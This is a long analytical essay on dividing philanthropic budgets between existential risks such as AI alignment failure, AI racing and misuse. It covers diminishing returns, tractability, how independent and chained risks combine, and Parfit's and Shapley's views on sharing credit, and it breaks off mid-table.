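Favaloro and Berger (2021) wrote *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* for Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. They used η = 0.375 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which searches for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. With that η, doubling the money lowers the value of the next dollar by only 23%.

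The exponent η describes how many opportunities there are just below the current standard. A funder who accepts grants half as good can spend twice as much in total if η = 1, and more than six times as much if η = 0.375. The lower value makes sense for something like mosquito nets, because there are usually more places that could use them.

To find the best division, we again make the next dollar equally valuable everywhere. That gives spending proportional to *s*^(1/η), which is very different from *s* when η is small:

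| Fall in value of the next dollar when spending doubles | η | Alignment failure | Racing | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% (logarithmic) | 1 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 29% (square root) | 0.5 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 23% | 0.375 | 74% | 21% | 5% |

At η = 0.375, alignment failure gets about 14 times as much as misuse, although its share of the risk is only 2.7 times as large. If returns didn't diminish at all, the best plan would put everything into one cause. The risk shares in the table are the same in all these cases, so they can't determine the budget on their own, even when every cause is equally tractable.

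It isn't clear which row fits AI safety. Favaloro and Berger expected returns to scientific research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic than returns to the GiveWell charities, because research and advocacy depend more on people. This was a prior rather than a measurement, but AI safety consists largely of research and advocacy, so it gives some support to the proportional rule. But Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found square-root returns in young fields and logarithmic returns in mature ones. Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number, which may not be a good measure of progress. If AI safety resembles a young field, the η = 0.5 row would fit better, and the largest cause should get more than a proportional share of spending.

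The choice of η also determines how much an error in a risk estimate distorts the budgets. *The Precipice* gives a probability for each major risk, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that these numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Suppose he overestimated one risk threefold relative to another. The ratio between their budgets would then be three times too high under logarithmic returns and almost 19 times too high at η = 0.375.

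Different causes can also have different values of η, so as a funder grows, more of its money should go where returns diminish slowly. Favaloro and Berger drew this conclusion about GiveWell's charities. A week later Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced $300 million for them, up from $100 million the year before. He had other reasons, including growth in the funder's assets and in the number of good opportunities. But a fixed percentage for each cause would have ruled out such an adjustment.

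### If some causes are more tractable

If returns are logarithmic and a doubling of resources solves a fraction *t*ᵢ of cause *i*, the same derivation gives spending proportional to *s*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ. Suppose a doubling solves 2% of alignment failure, 2% of racing and 8% of misuse. The products are in the ratio 100 to 62.5 to 150, so alignment should get 32% of the budget, racing 20% and misuse 48%, even though misuse has the smallest share of the risk.

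Ord allows for this by limiting his principle to risks that are equally tractable or whose tractability we can't compare. We can meet the second condition without believing the risks are equally tractable, as long as our expected value of *t* is the same for each. But saying we have no idea which risk is more tractable is a strong claim. The critics who complained that Ord hardly estimates tractability also objected that he relied on this condition even though people know something about how the risks differ.

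They suggested that greater uncertainty about alignment should lower its expected tractability. I don't think that follows from uncertainty alone.

Suppose doubling the resources for one cause has a 90% chance of solving 1% of the problem and a 10% chance of solving 21%. The expected value is 3%, which is higher than for a cause where doubling resources is certain to solve 2%, even though the uncertain cause will probably turn out to be less tractable. To support their conclusion, the critics need evidence that the extra uncertainty lies mostly on the pessimistic side. The lack of any precise account of how a catastrophe from misaligned AI would unfold may be such evidence.

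Ord also suggests in an endnote that changing the odds of a risk by a given factor may take about the same resources whatever the size of the risk. Halving the odds lowers a 50% risk to 33%, a fall of 17 percentage points, but lowers a 2% risk by only 1 point and a 98% risk by only 2. If so, work on middling risks would achieve the most. For small risks, the fall is almost proportional to the risk, as the proportional rule requires. But this is a heuristic about typical problems, and it can't replace looking at what a particular research programme might do.

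### How much tractability can vary

Someone might defend the rule by arguing that tractability varies too little to matter much. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it, then a doubling would solve 1% of a problem ten times less tractable, and solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. A thousandfold increase would probably solve more than 10% of most problems that people can solve at all. If a problem were ten times more tractable than typical, a single doubling would solve all of it, and few important problems that easy remain unsolved. So the tractability of most problems should fall within a hundredfold range.

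This is a good argument for problems with logarithmic returns, but not all problems have them. Some have roughly constant returns. Hauling away a pile of rubbish takes about the same effort per load until it is gone, so the next doubling can achieve far more than 10%. Other problems may be impossible to solve. For others, such as teleportation, nobody has a plan for solving them, and another researcher would hardly know what to try. People in the field disagree about whether alignment belongs in this last group.

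Even without the exceptions, tractability can vary a hundredfold, so the rule is reliable only when the risks differ by more than that. In the example, alignment failure's share is 2.7 times misuse's, so a threefold difference in tractability is enough to reverse their order.

### The ideal portfolio and the next dollar

Because real funders add to what others already spend, Ord recommends that individuals and groups use their resources to bring the world's portfolio closer to the ideal. That can mean giving nothing to the cause with the largest share.

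Suppose the world now spends $80 million on alignment, $5 million on racing and $15 million on misuse. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the value of the next dollar is proportional to share divided by spending:

| Cause | Share of risk | Present spending | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure | 50% | $80 million | 0.625 |
| Racing | 31.25% | $5 million | 6.25 |
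| Misuse | 18.75% | $15 million | 1.25 |

The next dollar does ten times as much good on racing as on alignment. Racing remains the best choice for the next $20 million, which lowers its marginal value to 1.25, the same as misuse. The following $40 million should be split between racing and misuse, bringing racing to $50 million and misuse to $30 million. Alignment should get more only after that, when the world would be spending $160 million, divided exactly in proportion to the risk shares.

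A small donor who splits a grant by risk share gets an average value of 2.5 per dollar, 40% of what the same grant would achieve if it all went to racing. A large funder loses less by splitting this way. One with $60 million to add still gets 88% of the greatest possible benefit, because after that much spending on racing, each further dollar there does much less.

The calculation requires knowing what others will spend, not just what they spend today. If a government is about to put $100 million into slowing the race, another donor's money will do much less there than the table suggests.

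### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often break the value of the next dollar into three factors. Importance is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar.

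In the example, if a doubling solves 2% of a problem, each 1% increase solves about 0.03% of it, and if a doubling solves 8%, each 1% increase solves about 0.12%. The effect of removing each cause gives its importance.

| Factor | Alignment failure | Racing | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (points of risk per 1% solved) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
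| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra $1 million) | 1.25 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Product (points of risk per extra $1 million) | 0.0045 | 0.060 | 0.032 |

Alignment failure is the most important cause, but funding work on it removes the least risk, less than a tenth as much as the best option. A funder who ranked the causes on importance alone would still choose it.

The factors make sense only when multiplied together. Suppose an analyst narrows the definition of a problem to half its original scope. Importance, the value of solving 1% of the problem, halves, but the same increase in resources now solves twice the percentage, so the product doesn't change.

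*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy used these ideas in its global health work. Where possible, Open Philanthropy estimated benefits per dollar directly and tried to equalise marginal benefits across programmes. When direct estimates were too difficult or error-prone, it used importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies rather than as separate goals. Oehlsen writes that tractability is typically the hardest of the three to assess, and that many causes end up in a vague middle range.

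If tractability doesn't help distinguish between causes, that leaves importance and neglectedness, which can be combined by dividing each cause's share of the risk by the spending on it. Open Philanthropy used a version of this ratio for lead poisoning. Oehlsen reports that lead accounts for about 1% of the global burden of disease but receives less than 0.01% of philanthropic funding. Donors spent about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost to lead, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. She takes this as a sign that donors may have overlooked cheap opportunities, but acknowledges that the ratio doesn't measure tractability. Her evidence for tractability includes Bangladesh, where testing, work with suppliers and fines reduced the proportion of turmeric samples containing lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

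The most defensible use of risk shares in choosing what to fund seems to be finding causes that deserve a closer look, such as one with 30% of the risk and 5% of the money. That cause might be a neglected opportunity, or people might have stayed away because they couldn't find anything useful to do.

### Shares that already count on a response

Another difficulty for the proportional rule is that a risk can have a small share in Ord's estimates either because it was never very dangerous or because he expects other people to deal with it. He writes that the estimates allow for the likelihood that humanity will take the risks seriously and make substantial efforts to reduce them, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the century to a game of Russian roulette that was heading for two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us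 to remove in time.

Suppose alignment failure would carry 15 points of risk and misuse 16 if nobody did any more work on either. Expected work lowers these to 12 and 4, so misuse makes up 25% of the remaining risk, compared with 52% without that work. A world planner who saw the 25% and moved most of the misuse money to alignment would remove the work that made misuse's share so small.

The rule's measure of risk should depend on how progress works. If each doubling of resources removes a fixed fraction of the original problem, the planner should use the risk before mitigation. If each doubling instead removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, that risk is *R* = *S*/*x*^*k*, where *S* is the size of the original problem, *x* is spending and *k* measures tractability. An extra dollar then removes *kR*/*x*, and with equal *k* the best division is proportional to the risk that remains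 after the spending. The planner can't simply look up that risk, because it depends on how the money is divided. For example, if two risks stand at 4 to 1 when spending on them is equal, and each doubling removes 10% of what remains, the best spending ratio is about 3.3 to 1.

A funder deciding on one grant needs to know how much risk would remain if everyone else did their expected work but the grant wasn't made. Published estimates may already include the grant's effect. Suppose the estimate of 4 points for misuse assumes that a screening law will pass, but the law will pass only if this funder funds a campaign for it, and misuse would carry 10 points without the law. The campaign then reduces the risk by 6 points, which is more than the 4 points the estimate gives for misuse.

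## How risks combine and what that does to the value of reducing each one

The budget calculations so far mostly add up the progress on separate causes, so cutting any risk by one percentage point counts the same. This is nearly right when all the risks are small. But if one of them is large, work on the others is worth less, because people who escape one catastrophe may still die in another.

### Independent risks

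Suppose the world faces several independent risks, so that whether one catastrophe would happen has no bearing on the others. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of catastrophe *i*, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − *p*ᵢ, and the chance of avoiding all *n* of them is the product

*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

Now lower risk *i* by an amount *d*. One factor rises from 1 − *p*ᵢ to 1 − *p*ᵢ + *d* and the rest stay the same, so the chance of survival becomes

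*S* × (1 − *p*ᵢ + *d*) / (1 − *p*ᵢ) = *S* + *S* × *d*/(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The gain is *S* × *d*/(1 − *p*ᵢ). Since *S* is the same whichever risk we work on, the best one to work on has the highest *d*/(1 − *p*ᵢ). Jonas Moss derives this rule in a forum post, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, and Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

How much the rule matters depends on how large the risks are:

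| The two risks | Chance of surviving both | After one point off the larger | After one point off the smaller | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 9 |
| 10% and 1% | 89.1% | 90.09% | 90% | 1.1 |

In the top row, taking a percentage point off the 10% risk helps only if the world survives the 90% risk, and there is only a 10% chance of that. A point off the 90% risk is more likely to help, because the world has a 90% chance of surviving the other risk. In the bottom row, the world will probably survive either risk, so it makes little difference which one we reduce.

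Moss applies the rule to somebody choosing a career, with risks of 90% from AI, 10% from pandemics and 1% from asteroids. This person could take the same number of percentage points off the asteroid risk as off the pandemic risk, but fewer off the AI risk. If we look at each risk in isolation, asteroids and pandemics tie for first place. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk makes work on pandemics 1.1 times as valuable as work on asteroids. It also makes AI the best choice, unless the person could take more than nine times as many points off the pandemic risk as off the AI risk.

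The rule compares reductions in percentage points, but people often describe reductions as percentages of the risk. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* gives the example of an 80% risk, which a relative reduction of 10% lowers to 72% and an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points lowers to 70%. If a given effort removes the same fraction *f* of any risk, the gain in survival is *S* × *f* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of the catastrophe. Removing a tenth of the 90% risk therefore does 81 times as much good as removing a tenth of the 10% risk, although the larger risk is only nine times as probable. Spending in proportion to probability would give the larger risk too little in this case.

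If halving the odds of a risk takes similar resources whatever its size, as Ord suggests, middling risks look like the best targets when considered individually. But suppose a world faces two independent risks, one of 50% and one of 98%, so that its chance of survival is 1%. Halving the odds of the 50% risk raises that chance to 1.33%. Halving the odds of the 98% risk raises it to 1.96%, because cutting that risk by about 2 percentage points nearly doubles the chance of surviving it.

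### How people divide a budget between risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget between independent risks and tested whether people come close to it. In their model, each risk has a baseline chance of survival, *s* = 1 − *p*, and an addressability, *a*, which is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. Returns are constant, so half the budget produces half the rise.

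The best plan depends only on the ratio *s*/*a* for each risk and starts with the risk that has the lowest ratio. Multiplying a risk's ratio by the budget gives the cost of doubling the chance of surviving that risk. An invented example with a budget of $100 million shows how the rule works.

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Points the whole budget would add | Cost of doubling the chance | Best allocation |
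|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 20 | $50 million | $75 million |
| Y | 40% | 40 | $100 million | $25 million |
| Z | 80% | 10 | $800 million | $0 |

The first $50 million should go to X, where doubling the chance of survival costs less. That raises the chance of surviving X to 20%. Doubling it again would cost $100 million, the same as for Y, so the planner should split the remaining $50 million equally between the two. X ends up with three times as much money as Y, even though a dollar spent on X adds half as many points to the chance of survival as a dollar spent on Y.

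This plan raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 3.2% to 10%. An even split would raise it to 7.4%, and putting everything into Y, where money buys the most points, would raise it to only 6.4%.

In the first experiment, in November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 783 finished and passed a check that they were following the task. Participants played the executive director of an organisation that works on existential risk, and divided an imaginary $100 million between projects against three independent disasters. Each participant received six of the 120 such problems the researchers had prepared.

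Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 when one project gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get the same amount. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03.

Participants also responded too little to how dangerous a risk already was. The researchers measured this by fitting a rule of thumb that gives separate weights to the baseline chance of survival and to addressability. The weights that best matched participants' allocations were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for addressability, while matching the best allocations required 3.63 and 2.98. So participants gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it needed, but baseline survival only about a quarter.

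One possible explanation is that participants tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances when they should have maximised the product. But someone who maximised the sum perfectly would put all the money into the most addressable risk, and participants didn't do that either.

The wording of the first experiment may explain the result, because it described how far money would reduce the chance of each disaster and left people to work out the survival chances themselves. In January 2024 the researchers gave new participants the same 120 problems, worded in two other ways. One group, of whom 797 passed the check, saw the chance of avoiding each disaster before and after spending the whole budget on it. The other group, of whom 492 passed, also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. This brought the total for all the experiments to 2,072 people.

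Neither new version brought people's allocations closer to the best ones: the correlation between the two was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both new versions. The average allocations resembled those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, and the fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 in one group and 0.40 in the other. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group given them failed the check, compared with about a third of the others.

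One of the tests the researchers report can't show whether wording made a difference. It found exactly no difference in mean allocations between the versions, but each participant's three allocations add up to the whole budget, so the mean is always a third. The correlations are better evidence that wording made no difference, as is a further analysis that allowed for the fixed total and found no significant effect.

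Elga and colleagues conclude that comparing projects one by one on risk reduction per dollar, as shoppers compare groceries on price per ounce, can lead people to a poor overall plan. They suggest showing decision-makers several complete ways to divide the budget, each labelled with its effect on total risk, but they didn't test this in their experiments. They also acknowledge that constant returns are unrealistic and that they studied members of the public, so someone should repeat the work with policymakers.

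Nine earlier experiments with 3,653 people found nearly the opposite error. In *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022), participants could improve their chances of success when two independent things both had to go right. Suppose one has a 20% chance and the other 40%, for an 8% chance of overall success. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would increase the overall chance to 14% in either case. People tended to prefer improving the weaker chance, even when the alternative was to raise the 40% to 74%, which is better. A sample of managers showed the same bias when the problem described the risks without numbers.

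These results may be compatible. Lewis and colleagues mostly asked people to evaluate an improvement to one of two chances, which draws attention to the bigger obstacle, whereas dividing a budget three ways makes an even split tempting. They also found signs that less attentive participants favoured improving the stronger chance, probably because that improvement was larger in percentage points. The experiments don't show that people always neglect the greatest danger, but people did not reliably use the right ratio in either set, so a funder should do the multiplication on paper.

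### Whether the correction matters for modest risks

When Adam Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo objected that its problems were unrealistic. In the study's illustrated example, the chances of disaster are 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thinks that human extinction in the near term is very unlikely from any cause. If every risk is at most 10%, the chance of surviving each one is close to 1, and reducing several risks lowers the total risk by nearly the sum of the separate reductions. A funder can then choose the project that removes the most risk per dollar, provided returns don't diminish.

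Elga largely agreed. He calculated that a small improvement against a risk with a 90% chance of survival is worth 10% more than the same improvement against a risk with a 99% chance. If the more dangerous risk had an 80% chance of survival, the difference would be about 24%. He called the difference modest when survival chances are above 90%, and noted that Ord says in his appendix that the effect fades when risks are close to zero.

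Grilo seems right about the arithmetic, and the correction is small in the main example too. If the pathways are independent, with a 12% risk from alignment failure and 4% from misuse, cutting alignment risk by one percentage point lowers total risk by 9% more than cutting misuse risk by one point. To match the alignment programme, the misuse policy would have to remove 3.3 times as large a fraction of its pathway's risk, instead of 3 times. This difference doesn't matter in practice because nobody knows the effect of either intervention that accurately.

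How the risks combine matters a great deal to pessimists, though. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 90% and an independent risk from misuse at 10% should value a one-percentage-point reduction in the misalignment risk nine times as highly as the same reduction in the misuse risk. Two people could agree completely about how a misuse policy would affect misuse and still disagree about whether to fund it, because they disagree about misalignment.

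### Risks that occur together

Assuming that risks are independent can give a worse approximation of the total risk than adding them up. Ord suggests starting with independence, then checking how the answer changes if the risks are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated. He expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks, which is plausible because a government that handles one danger badly will probably handle others badly too.

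The two pathways from the main example show how much the value of reducing each risk could change. In the last row of this table, misuse leads to catastrophe only when alignment failure would have done so anyway.

| How the 12% and 4% risks occur | Total risk | Fall in total risk if misuse vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 16% | 4 points |
| Independently | 15.5% | 3.5 points |
| Misuse only alongside alignment failure | 12% | 0 points |

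The last row is an extreme case of overdetermination. But even a moderate positive correlation between the risks can lower the value of removing misuse by more than switching from adding to multiplying does.

Correlations in our uncertainty about the risks also affect the value of interventions. Moss shows that his rule still works with average values when we are unsure of the probabilities, as long as our uncertainties about different causes are independent. A reader doubted this independence because some unknowns, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, affect many risks at once. Moss replied that the uncertainties would often be independent, giving AI and pandemics as an example.

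That example isn't convincing, because the competence of governments could affect both risks. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and the pandemic risk is 10% if they are competent and 90% if they are not. One AI policy would lower the risk from AI by 2 percentage points, but only under competent governments. Another would lower it by 2 points, but only under incompetent ones. Each policy lowers the AI risk by 1 point on average. Yet the first raises overall survival by 0.9 points (½ × 2 × 0.9) and the second by only 0.1, because the second helps only when a pandemic will probably strike anyway. Using the averages would give 0.5 points for each policy.

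### Chains in which every step is necessary

In the examples so far, each risk could cause a catastrophe without the others. Other catastrophes require several things to go wrong in sequence. Suppose terrorists can cause a catastrophic pandemic only if three things happen: they get access to a dangerous AI model (80% likely), they use it to make a pathogen (50%), and public health measures fail to contain the outbreak (40%). Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%.

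| Step | Probability | Shapley share (points) | Removal effect (points) | Total risk after ten points off this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 80% | 5.3 | 16 | 14% |
| Making the pathogen | 50% | 5.3 | 16 | 12.8% |
| Failure to contain it | 40% | 5.3 | 16 | 12% |

The Shapley shares are equal because there is no risk until all three steps are possible. Whichever step we add last adds all 16 points, and each step is added last in a third of the orders. The removal effects are equal too, because making any step impossible prevents the catastrophe. But cutting the third step's probability by ten points lowers the risk twice as much as cutting the first step's by ten points, so equal shares and equal removal effects don't mean that equal reductions do equal good.

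If *P* is the total risk, lowering the probability of step *i* by *d* reduces *P* by *P* × *d*/*p*ᵢ. We divide here by the chance that the step happens, whereas for independent risks we divided by the chance of avoiding the catastrophe. So in a chain, a one-point cut does the most good when it is made to the least likely step, while among independent risks it does the most good when it is made to the most likely one. A ten-point cut to the 40% step lowers the total risk by a quarter, but the same cut to the 80% step lowers it by only an eighth.

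Knowing that one danger is 80% likely and another 40% isn't enough to tell which to work on. The choice also depends on whether either one alone would cause a catastrophe or both would have to happen, which is easy to miss in a list of percentages.

### Layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a chain to study how to divide money between ways of stopping the same risk. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. The probability of extinction is

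*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the probability of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one we can halve the most times with the money available. In the pathogen example, halving any one of them brings the risk down to 8%. That requires cutting the chance of access by 40 percentage points, or the chance that containment fails by only 20, so containment is the better target if each point costs the same to remove at every step.

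However, reducing one probability by a percentage point often costs more than reducing another by the same amount. A probability close to 100% can be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do at that stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

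They conclude that a large enough budget should strengthen all three layers, provided each has a decent chance of stopping the risk. As the cheap improvements to one layer run out, another becomes equally good value. If a small budget would be spent before that happens, it should all go to the best layer. The advice to defend in depth is therefore mainly for governments and funders acting together. A single donor should probably find out which layer others have neglected.

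Each later probability in the chain applies only to cases that got past the earlier defences, so changing those defences can change the later probabilities. Suppose there are 100 terrorist plots, 50 by amateurs and 50 by experts. Each amateur plot has a 10% chance of beating the later defences and each expert plot has a 70% chance. If none are stopped early, the average chance is 40%, and 40 plots are expected to succeed. A screening rule that stops all the amateur plots halves the number of plots but raises the average chance to 70%, so the expected number of successes falls only to 35. A funder who assumed the average would stay at 40% would expect 20 successes.

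Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers and between risks. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow its spread but delay research on a treatment. They might also make it harder for terrorists to act.

The same article discusses risk factors that weaken several layers at once, such as regional wars that make it harder for countries to cooperate. In its aviation example, the deadliest accident in the industry's history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes to this one, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack would not have caused the collision by itself, but it removed a safeguard.

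Small effects on several layers compound. If racing between AI developers made each of the three layers 10% more likely to fail, total risk would rise by 33%, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33. A policy that made each layer 10% less likely to fail would cut the risk by 27%. Someone who evaluated the policy on just one layer would count only a 10% reduction, little more than a third of its value.

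A defence late in the chain can also reduce several risks without removing any of their causes. Suppose better emergency plans would stop a quarter of the catastrophes on each of the alignment and misuse pathways in the main example. Total risk would fall from 16% to 12%, the same reduction as eliminating misuse. Dividing the risk between alignment failure, racing and misuse does not reveal this option.

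### When one intervention changes the value of another

In the three-cause example, if the race ended, the alignment programme would lower risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.6. The risk from misuse would also halve, so the misuse policy would lower risk by 0.8 points instead of 1.6. Each would still remove the same share of the risk on its own pathway, but there would be less risk there to remove.

Ending the race could also change whether the alignment programme or the misuse policy is better. Suppose the alignment programme cut its pathway by 15% instead of 5%. It would save 1.8 points at present, against 1.6 for the misuse policy, but only 0.6 points without racing, against 0.8 for the misuse policy. A funder who expects governments to stop the race soon should therefore choose the misuse policy, and one who expects the race to continue should choose the alignment programme, even if they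 agree on every number in the example.

This overlap hardly matters for small interventions. The original alignment programme, the misuse policy and the agreement that cuts racing's amplification by a tenth would separately reduce the risk by 0.6, 1.6 and 1.0 points. These add up to 3.2 points, while the three together would reduce it by 3.08. The overlap grows with the size of the interventions. An agreement that halved the amplification would reduce the risk by 5 points and a programme that halved the alignment pathway would reduce it by 6, but together they would reduce it by 9 instead of 11. So adding up separate estimates is reasonable for a handful of modest grants but misleading for a plan meant to eliminate most of the risk.

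Reducing one risk can also make it more valuable to reduce another. If two independent risks are 90% and 10%, cutting the smaller by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 points. If other people brought the larger risk down to 10%, the same cut would add 0.9 points. A misuse specialist who is pessimistic about alignment therefore has another reason to hope that alignment researchers succeed, since their success would make the specialist's own work more valuable.

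Some interventions are worth more together than separately. Suppose a research project develops a technique that would cut the risk from the alignment pathway by 30% if every developer used it, but it would be used voluntarily in only a fifth of development. If the benefit is proportional to use, the research alone saves 0.72 points. A law requiring developers to use the technique saves nothing if the technique doesn't exist. Together, the research and the law save 3.6 points. The campaign for the law is therefore worth 2.88 points if the funder knows the research will succeed, and nothing if the funder knows it will fail.

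## Sharing credit for a joint result and choosing what to do

Suppose one funder pays for the research in the last example and another pays for the campaign. Together they lower the risk by 3.6 points. The research funder can claim all 3.6, because the law would not have lowered the risk without the research, and the campaign funder can claim the 2.88 that the law added. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 6.48 points, 80% more than the two funders achieved.

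Dividing the 3.6 points among the funders would tidy up their annual reports, but a funder who used the shares to decide what to pay for could make serious mistakes.

### Parfit's two rescue missions

The best-known argument against choosing by shares comes from moral philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) attacked what he called the share-of-the-total view. On this view, when several people produce a benefit together, each does an amount of good equal to their share of it.

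In the first of his two main cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. The weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise a lift and save them all. Five people are available, but one of them, Ann, could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself, and the remaining four would still save the miners. If all five stand on the platform, Ann's share is 20 lives. The share-of-the-total view favours joining because 20 is more than ten, but if Ann joins, the ten other people die needlessly.

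In the second case, only four people can reach the platform, and the hundred will die if any of the four stays away. Ann, one of the four, could instead save fifty other people alone. Her share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so the view favours saving the fifty, although fifty more people would then die than if she joined the rescue.

| Mission | Ann's share if she joins | Lives she could save alone | Total saved if she joins | Total saved if she goes elsewhere |
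|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Second | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. When Ann is trying to help people as much as possible, she should choose the act after which the most people are saved.
2. On the share-of-the-total view, she should choose the act that gives her the largest share.
3. In the first mission, joining gives her the larger share, but more people live if she goes elsewhere.
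4. In the second, going elsewhere gives her the larger share, but more people live if she joins.
5. So she should not choose by her share.

The first premise covers only occasions when we should do as much good for others as we can. Parfit notes that under every moral theory worth considering, we should sometimes do this. Other duties, such as a promise to join the rescue, are therefore not an objection to the premise.

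He also considers repairing the view by having Ann subtract whatever her joining takes away from the other rescuers' shares. In the first mission, each of the other four drops from 25 lives to 20, a loss of 20 in total, so her corrected figure is 20 − 20, or zero, which is right. In the second mission, her joining raises the other three from zero to 25 each, so a further correction adds their gains, and her figure becomes 25 + 75, or 100. With both corrections, Ann and everyone else on the platform each count the whole difference they make, so the view no longer divides credit among them.

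Parfit sees nothing wrong with each of the four saying that she saves a hundred lives, with the others' help. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post defending him, gives the example of a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The win required the debater and both judges in the majority, so each of the three can claim the same victory. The removal effects in the main example added up to 26 points, more than the total of 16, for the same reason.

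The difference Ann makes depends on what other people will do, which she may not know. Suppose that in the first mission the fifth rescuer might not turn up to take her place. If she joins, the hundred miners are saved for certain. If she goes elsewhere, she saves ten other people, and the miners are saved only if the replacement comes, so she should go only if she is more than 90% sure that the replacement will come. A funder who leaves a project for others to pick up similarly needs to estimate how likely they are to do so.

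Ann's acts correspond to interventions, the lives to points of risk removed, and her share to a funder's credit for the reduction. A cause's risk share divides up a harm instead of a rescue, but it can mislead in the same two ways. It was too high for the two companies with the same hidden flaw, like Ann's share in the first mission, and too low for racing, like her share in the second. Parfit's argument does not settle whether the cause with the largest share is the best target.

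### The trouble with reasoning alone

The opposing case starts from the problem of everybody counting the whole of a joint result. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposes that people who work together should maximise their Shapley values instead of the difference each of them makes, which he calls counterfactual impact. Shapley values are calculated for people in the same way as for causes.

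In his first example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each can claim 15 units, because P would have failed without either of them. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each can claim only 10, but the world gets 20 units instead of 15. Donors who want the largest claim will therefore choose P. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, which favours the better plan.

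Part of the trouble is that Alice is comparing two cases in which Bob acts differently. Her 15 assumes that he gives to P, and her 10 assumes that he gives to R. She should hold his choice fixed. If he gives to P, she should too, because the total is then 15 rather than 10. If he gives to R, she should fund Q, which makes the total 20, rather than P, which leaves it at 10. So careful reasoning about her own gift needn't lead her to the worse plan, but if she and Bob have already settled on P, neither has a reason to switch alone.

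Parfit describes a case of this problem in which two people each do the best thing available given what the other does, but still end up with the second-best outcome. He argues that doing the best single act isn't always enough. In his view, people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and should persuade the group to do so if they can.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a forum post that supports Shapley values, describes the opposite failure, in which nobody acts. Suppose three teams could each try to develop a vaccine, with independent 50% chances of success. If two teams try, the third changes the outcome only if they both fail and it succeeds, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. If a vaccine is worth three times the cost of an attempt, each team may decide not to try because it expects the other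 two to, leaving nobody to develop the vaccine.

One reader replied that the 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try, and that a team that thinks the others might not try should use a higher number. The reader added that three teams with the same goal could talk and agree on how many should try.

### Shares measure the average

Shapley values don't solve the vaccine problem either. The table gives the expected value of the vaccine minus the cost of the attempts, in multiples of the cost of one attempt.

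| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Net gain if a vaccine is worth 3 | Net gain if a vaccine is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
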